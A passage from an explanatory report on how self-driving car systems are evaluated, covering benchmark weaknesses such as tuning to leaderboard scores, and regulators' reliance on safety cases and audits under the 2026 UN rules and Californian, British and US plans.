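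The final problem is that people tune their systems to the score. Besides stopping early, they can submit the same software repeatedly and advertise only the best result. CARLA allows 20 submissions a month, and *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* found that identical software could get scores more than a point apart. The best of 20 submissions would on average score almost two standard deviations above the software's true average. Jaeger and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs and publishing the average, but many papers still report only one run.

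A secret test also can't show how a team achieved its score. Jaeger and colleagues report that the published code for the top three systems on an earlier CARLA leaderboard performed much worse than the systems' leaderboard scores. They suspect this is why progress on that version stopped. A newer version doesn't help if few people use it. In August 2025, *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* preferred the old leaderboard because it had 31 submissions, compared with three on version 2.0.

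### What benchmarks do well

Researchers know about most of these problems because the benchmarks are open. Zhai and colleagues could test a blind network on nuScenes without asking permission, and Li and colleagues could repeat the experiment with stricter rules. Nobody outside Tesla can run such checks on its customers' crash data. The blind network has since become a standard check, used by both Bench2Drive and NAVSIM, because a measure that gives a good score to a car that can't see is faulty.

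Benchmarks also let researchers repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like and change one thing at a time. Gerstenecker and colleagues drove cars at a painted wall and then repeated the drive without the wall, which an examiner could never do safely. Their scenarios and tools are public, so any developer could run the same tests privately on its own software.

CARLA's leaderboard is also a working example of outside testing. Its server runs every entry on the same secret routes and calculates the scores by a published formula. NAVSIM's leaderboard also requires entrants to release their code and removes entries that others can't reproduce. Commercial developers would probably refuse to release their code, but a regulator with a secret scenario suite could still copy CARLA's arrangement.

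## Safety cases and audits as the regulators' alternative

Researchers compare driving systems by giving them all the same test, but regulators mostly ask each developer to explain in writing why its cars are safe enough, and then check the explanation. Engineers call the explanation and its evidence a safety case. In June 2026 a United Nations forum made safety cases central to the first global rules for self-driving cars, and California's new rules, adopted in April, also require them.

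### From a claim to the evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers in this city". Nobody can check that directly, so the developer divides it into smaller claims. The developer then supplies evidence for each smaller claim and an argument that the main claim must be true if all the smaller ones are.

One small claim might be that a robotaxi driving at 30 miles per hour will stop for anyone on a crosswalk. Suppose that the software takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 4 meters per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop. The car travels 6.7 meters before it starts braking and another 22.5 meters before it stops. It therefore has to notice the pedestrian from about 30 meters away, and the developer has to support several further claims:

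| Claim | Possible evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices a pedestrian from 30 meters away | Track tests with dummies, recordings from real streets | Darkness, heavy rain or a dirty sensor |
| The software starts braking within half a second | Simulated crossings | A pedestrian who hesitates at the curb |
| The car can brake at 4 meters per second squared | Brake tests, maintenance records | Ice or worn tires |
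| The car slows down if something hides part of the crosswalk | Track tests with a parked van | A crosswalk that is missing from the map |

A developer could easily forget the last claim, and without it the argument is incomplete, even if the evidence for the other three is perfect. If a van hides the pedestrian until the car is 15 meters away, the car can stop in time only if it was going no faster than about 20 miles per hour.

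A reviewer also has to judge how much the evidence proves. If a car detects a pedestrian dummy in time in all 1,000 track tests, it could still miss up to 0.3 percent of pedestrians, or 300 in every 100,000 encounters, by the same arithmetic as for a clean crash record. The developer might reply that the car has both cameras and lidar, and that each misses no more than 0.3 percent. Both would then miss the same pedestrian at most about once in 111,000 encounters, but only if their failures were independent. Thick fog can impair both at once, so the reviewer should ask for tests in fog or insist that the car stay off the road in it.

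UL 4600 is a standard that helps people find such gaps. The American safety organization Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, and Koopman led the work on it. It lists the subjects that a safety case for a self-driving vehicle must address, including sensors, machine learning, pedestrians, maintenance and software updates. It doesn't prescribe a driving test or say how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow it and still have cars that crash at very different rates.

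### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related sets of rules. The first, a UN Regulation, is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before they can be sold. The second, a global technical regulation, comes under a separate agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

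According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system. This is a set of procedures for finding risks, deciding who is responsible for them and correcting mistakes, from the first designs until the cars leave service. The manufacturer must also test its driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, because each method makes up for weaknesses in the others.

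The safety case then combines the results into an argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report safety problems to the authorities. The cars must also record data that investigators can use after a crash.

The new rules require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The older UN rule for highway lane-keeping also uses such a driver as its standard, but specifies the driver's reaction times and braking forces. The new rules are much less specific. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the American law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. It quotes several of the requirements, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

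The UN Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. In a treaty notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. If more than one-fifth of them object, the Regulation will not take effect. A document to help authorities interpret both sets of rules is unfinished, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

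The global technical regulation does not bind any company until a country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start that process, and to notify the forum in writing if it decides it can't adopt the rules. China is already preparing a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions, its representative said in a session recorded in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

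### Why the drafters avoided pass marks

In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

One likely reason is that the rules cover many kinds of vehicle, from small robotaxis to buses and heavy trucks. A fixed list of tests that suited a freeway truck would make little sense for a shuttle in a retirement community. In *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, the lawyer Gardner (2026) adds that automated driving is too complex for any single validation method to be enough. Manufacturers could also have trained their software to pass fixed tests.

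The drafters also lacked agreed measures. NHTSA acknowledged in January 2025 that the data and methods needed for performance standards "do not yet exist". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and self-driving developers, reminded the agency of that statement.

The drafters also wanted rules that countries with very different legal systems could use. Sidley's lawyers point out that governments can fit the safety case approach into their own procedures. The international carmakers' association praised the result for bridging the two systems. Getting China, the European Union and the United States to agree on a pass mark would have been much harder.

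This flexibility largely leaves it to the manufacturer to decide how safe its cars must be. If one company aims for no more than one injury crash per million miles and another for no more than one per two million, both may be able to prove that they met their own target. While the European Union was drafting its approval rules for automated vehicles, the road safety group ETSC objected to a provision of this kind. It wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers to show that they had reached it.

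### What an approval authority checks for itself

Under the January draft of the UN rules, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, judges whether the simulator and other test facilities are credible, and assesses the safety case. It doesn't repeat all of the manufacturer's tests, but it may run confirmatory tests of its own, including on real roads. The Alliance complained that the draft let each country decide whether to run them and did not define the scenarios precisely.

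A small number of confirmatory tests can reveal widespread problems but not rare ones. Suppose a manufacturer reports that its car passed 10,000 simulated scenarios, and the authority repeats 50 of them at random. If the car fails 5 percent of the scenarios, the authority has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails 0.5 percent, the chance is 22 percent. The authority would do better to choose the cases where the argument looks weakest, though the results could not be used to estimate how often the car fails overall.

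The European Union already has criteria for judging a manufacturer's results, especially those from simulations. Its approval rules also specify what the manufacturer must report once the vehicles are in use. The European Commission (2025) later published guidance on the tests that approval authorities carry out themselves.

Much depends on the approving authority's expertise, because countries that apply a UN Regulation recognize each other's approvals. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on authorities' competence also applied to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the approving authority. A manufacturer might therefore be tempted to apply wherever it expected the easiest review. ETSC also questioned how, under the draft European rules, an authority in one country would check that a car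 obeys another country's traffic laws.

### California's stages and Britain's principles

California requires both a safety case and a minimum number of test miles. Under the rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must test first with a safety driver and then with nobody at the wheel before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each test stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV. The safety case must cover the company's operations as well as its hardware and software.

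Fifty thousand miles is enough to expose an immature system but far too few to show that a good one is safe. Waymo's fleet drives that far in a little over two hours. At the rate IIHS found for human drivers, a car would average about 0.2 police-reportable crashes over that distance. Even a car that crashed five times as often would have a 36 percent chance of finishing a stage without one. So the stages limit how many people a company can put at risk while its system is new, but most of the evidence that the system is safe has to come from the safety case.

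The new rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather after granting a permit. This makes it easier to act on a partial failure, such as Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones, because the DMV doesn't have to shut down the whole service.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A statement of safety principles will explain what that means, and ministers will use it to decide which vehicles to allow on public roads. The government published a draft of the statement on June 17, 2026 (UK government, *Automated vehicles*, 2026).

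The UK's draft statement of safety principles for automated vehicles contains ten principles, and the consultation on it closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles cover vehicle control, noticing and anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions (UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027. The full set of rules should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a ministry letter.

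A principle about anticipating hazards could cover behavior that a crash rate doesn't capture, such as a robotaxi driving too fast past parked cars near a school. But inspectors will need a way to measure anticipation, or two of them could disagree about the same drive.

The British principles will also guide a yearly evaluation of how authorized fleets perform. If the government evaluated every company the same way and published the results by name, passengers could compare services, which they can't do from an approval alone. Gardner expects the UN rules to inform the technical side of British approvals, while the Act adds separate requirements for authorization, operators' licenses and monitoring.

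### Federal plans in the United States

American law favors tests over safety cases. Federal vehicle standards have to be objective, and a safety case depends on judgment. The Alliance argues that a requirement to write a safety case therefore doesn't belong in a vehicle standard, though NHTSA could put it in another type of regulation. The United States supported the UN rules, but Sidley's lawyers think it will almost certainly not adopt them into American law.

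NHTSA is instead working on a rule called "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (2127-AM99 in the federal rulemaking agenda). The agency envisions objective, repeatable tests of behavioral competencies, much like the license-style part of the Michigan test. This would be a big change for NHTSA, which acknowledged in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that its earlier notices had focused more on vehicle design than on how the driving system performs.

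When Morrison, NHTSA's head, described the plan in July 2026, self-driving cars had been struggling with situations that human drivers commonly handle. Waymo had recently recalled thousands of vehicles, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Morrison also told companies to keep their cars out of the way of emergency crews, and said the agency would meet with developers about it. Crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", he told Bloomberg in an interview republished by Claims Journal.

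A national strategy followed on September 3. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive. But the strategy creates no binding obligations (Fischer 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*), and NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice to ask for comments. It would normally then have to publish a proposed rule, take more comments and write the final version, which is a lot to finish by January 2029.

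NHTSA may cover some of the same topics as a safety case in voluntary guidance for American companies. Fischer expects the agency's updated guidance, its first since 2017, to address remote operations, software updates, emergency crews and safety management systems. NHTSA has more power over companies that need an exemption from existing standards. It is letting Zoox deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, under oversight that the agency can adapt as the technology changes.

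Congress could give NHTSA clearer powers. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand the agency's authority over self-driving cars and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026) urged senators to include such a framework in that year's surface transportation bill. By the summer the legislation had stalled.

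If Congress overrode the states before NHTSA had finished its tests, California might lose the power to demand a safety case, with no federal requirement to replace it. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 52 percent of American adults wanted local governments to keep the power to decide whether and how self-driving cars may use their roads, and 21 percent did not.

### What a safety case can cover that a test can't

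A safety case can be adapted to almost any design. A car with only cameras needs different evidence from one with lidar, but a regulator can ask both developers to show that their cars notice pedestrians in time. A safety case can also cover parts of the service that an examiner would never see on a track, such as how often staff clean the sensors and who decides to suspend rides in a storm.

During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops. If each had taken two minutes of a remote worker's time, the company would have needed about 53 hours of help, most of it at once. Testing one car, however thoroughly, would not have revealed that surge in demand. A reviewer of a safety case could have asked how many cars might need help at the same time and how many people would be available to help them.

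Regulators are still working out how to cover failures that affect a whole fleet. In October 2026 the European Commission suggested that a second phase of the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for such failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation.

A safety case is also supposed to change when events prove part of it wrong, which is why the UN rules require monitoring after approval. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, said that the "true test" of these systems would come from operational experience. After three Waymo cars entered the closed construction zone near Burlingame, a regulator with Waymo's safety case could have looked up the evidence for the company's earlier corrections and asked why that evidence had been misleading.

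An audit of procedures has a narrower purpose. It can show that a company investigates every near miss and trains its remote staff, as the TÜV SÜD audit did for Waymo's remote assistance. Good procedures probably make good driving more likely, but a company can follow them carefully and still have software that brakes too late. The Alliance similarly argues that rules about a company's processes do not set a minimum level of safety.

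### Why the results are hard to compare

A passenger in Austin could not choose between Waymo and Tesla by comparing their safety cases, because each company would structure its argument differently, choose its own evidence and describe its own operating area. One might support its claim about crosswalks with 10,000 track tests, and the other with a simulation and an expert's opinion. A regulator could reasonably accept both without knowing which car was better at stopping for pedestrians.

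The developer also writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. Even an honest team will tend to look for evidence that supports the claim, and may not think of the parked van. An outsider might think of it, but much of a safety case is confidential because it describes how the system works and where it is weak. The UN rules require incidents to be reported to authorities, which is useful for supervision but doesn't by itself give passengers or researchers access to the reports.

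Those reports may not be comparable between countries either. The Alliance complained that, under the draft's definition, someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy could count as injured. It also warned, as the IIHS researchers had, that an automated car may need a tow after a very minor crash. If one country counts these incidents and another doesn't, companies in the first will appear to have worse records.

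### The argument over independent checks

Consumer Reports (2026) wants outsiders to verify companies' safety cases. In a February 2026 letter to the Senate, it wrote that manufacturers should not "grade their own homework", whether Congress chose safety cases or performance standards. It wanted both, along with public data on near misses and hard braking. Under its proposal, companies could keep real trade secrets confidential, but not safety data or embarrassing incidents.

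Later that month, Consumer Reports (2026) suggested to NHTSA that it either direct the evaluations itself or require independent experts to do them. It warned that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". Its surveys suggest that the public would support stricter rules. Sixty-eight percent of American adults wanted self-driving cars to meet tougher safety standards than ordinary cars, and 79 percent at least somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that a car can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver.

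The Alliance accepts that an independent view can strengthen a safety case but objects to requiring outside review before cars go on the road. It says that NHTSA lacks the legal authority and staff for this, and that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the UN draft. It also argues that long reviews could delay technology that would prevent crashes. The Alliance would let a company's own employees do the review if they were sufficiently separate from the team that built the system, and would have NHTSA audit documents and concentrate on problems after deployment. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) also asked for checks that are proportionate to the risk and fit existing American rules.

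Qualified reviewers are scarce, and a hurried review by people who don't understand the software might be worse than none, because the public would trust it. This is mainly a reason to train more reviewers and have them check the most important claims first. A company's internal reviewers know the system better than outsiders do and can find mistakes early, but they can't replace an outside check, because their employer loses money every week its launch is late.

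The Alliance also worries about lawsuits. American courts can require companies to hand over internal documents, so an engineer who writes frankly about a weakness may create evidence against the company. If that makes engineers less frank, the safety case becomes less useful. The Alliance therefore wants legal protection for internal safety analyses and confidentiality agreements for reviewers. Some protection seems reasonable, as long as it doesn't hide crash data or let a company avoid responsibility for a danger it knew about.

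An independent expert can review a confidential document and publish only the conclusions. Those conclusions would be useful to passengers only if a regulator asked every reviewer to report the same things, such as the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian at night, and to name the software version.

Consumer Reports and the Alliance agree that regulators need something more measurable than a comparison with a "competent and careful" human driver. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria that NHTSA can enforce, and the Alliance wants performance measures based on specific scenarios. The Alliance suggested that NHTSA could use its New Car Assessment Program, which awards the five-star crash ratings, to check whether automated driving systems reach a set threshold.
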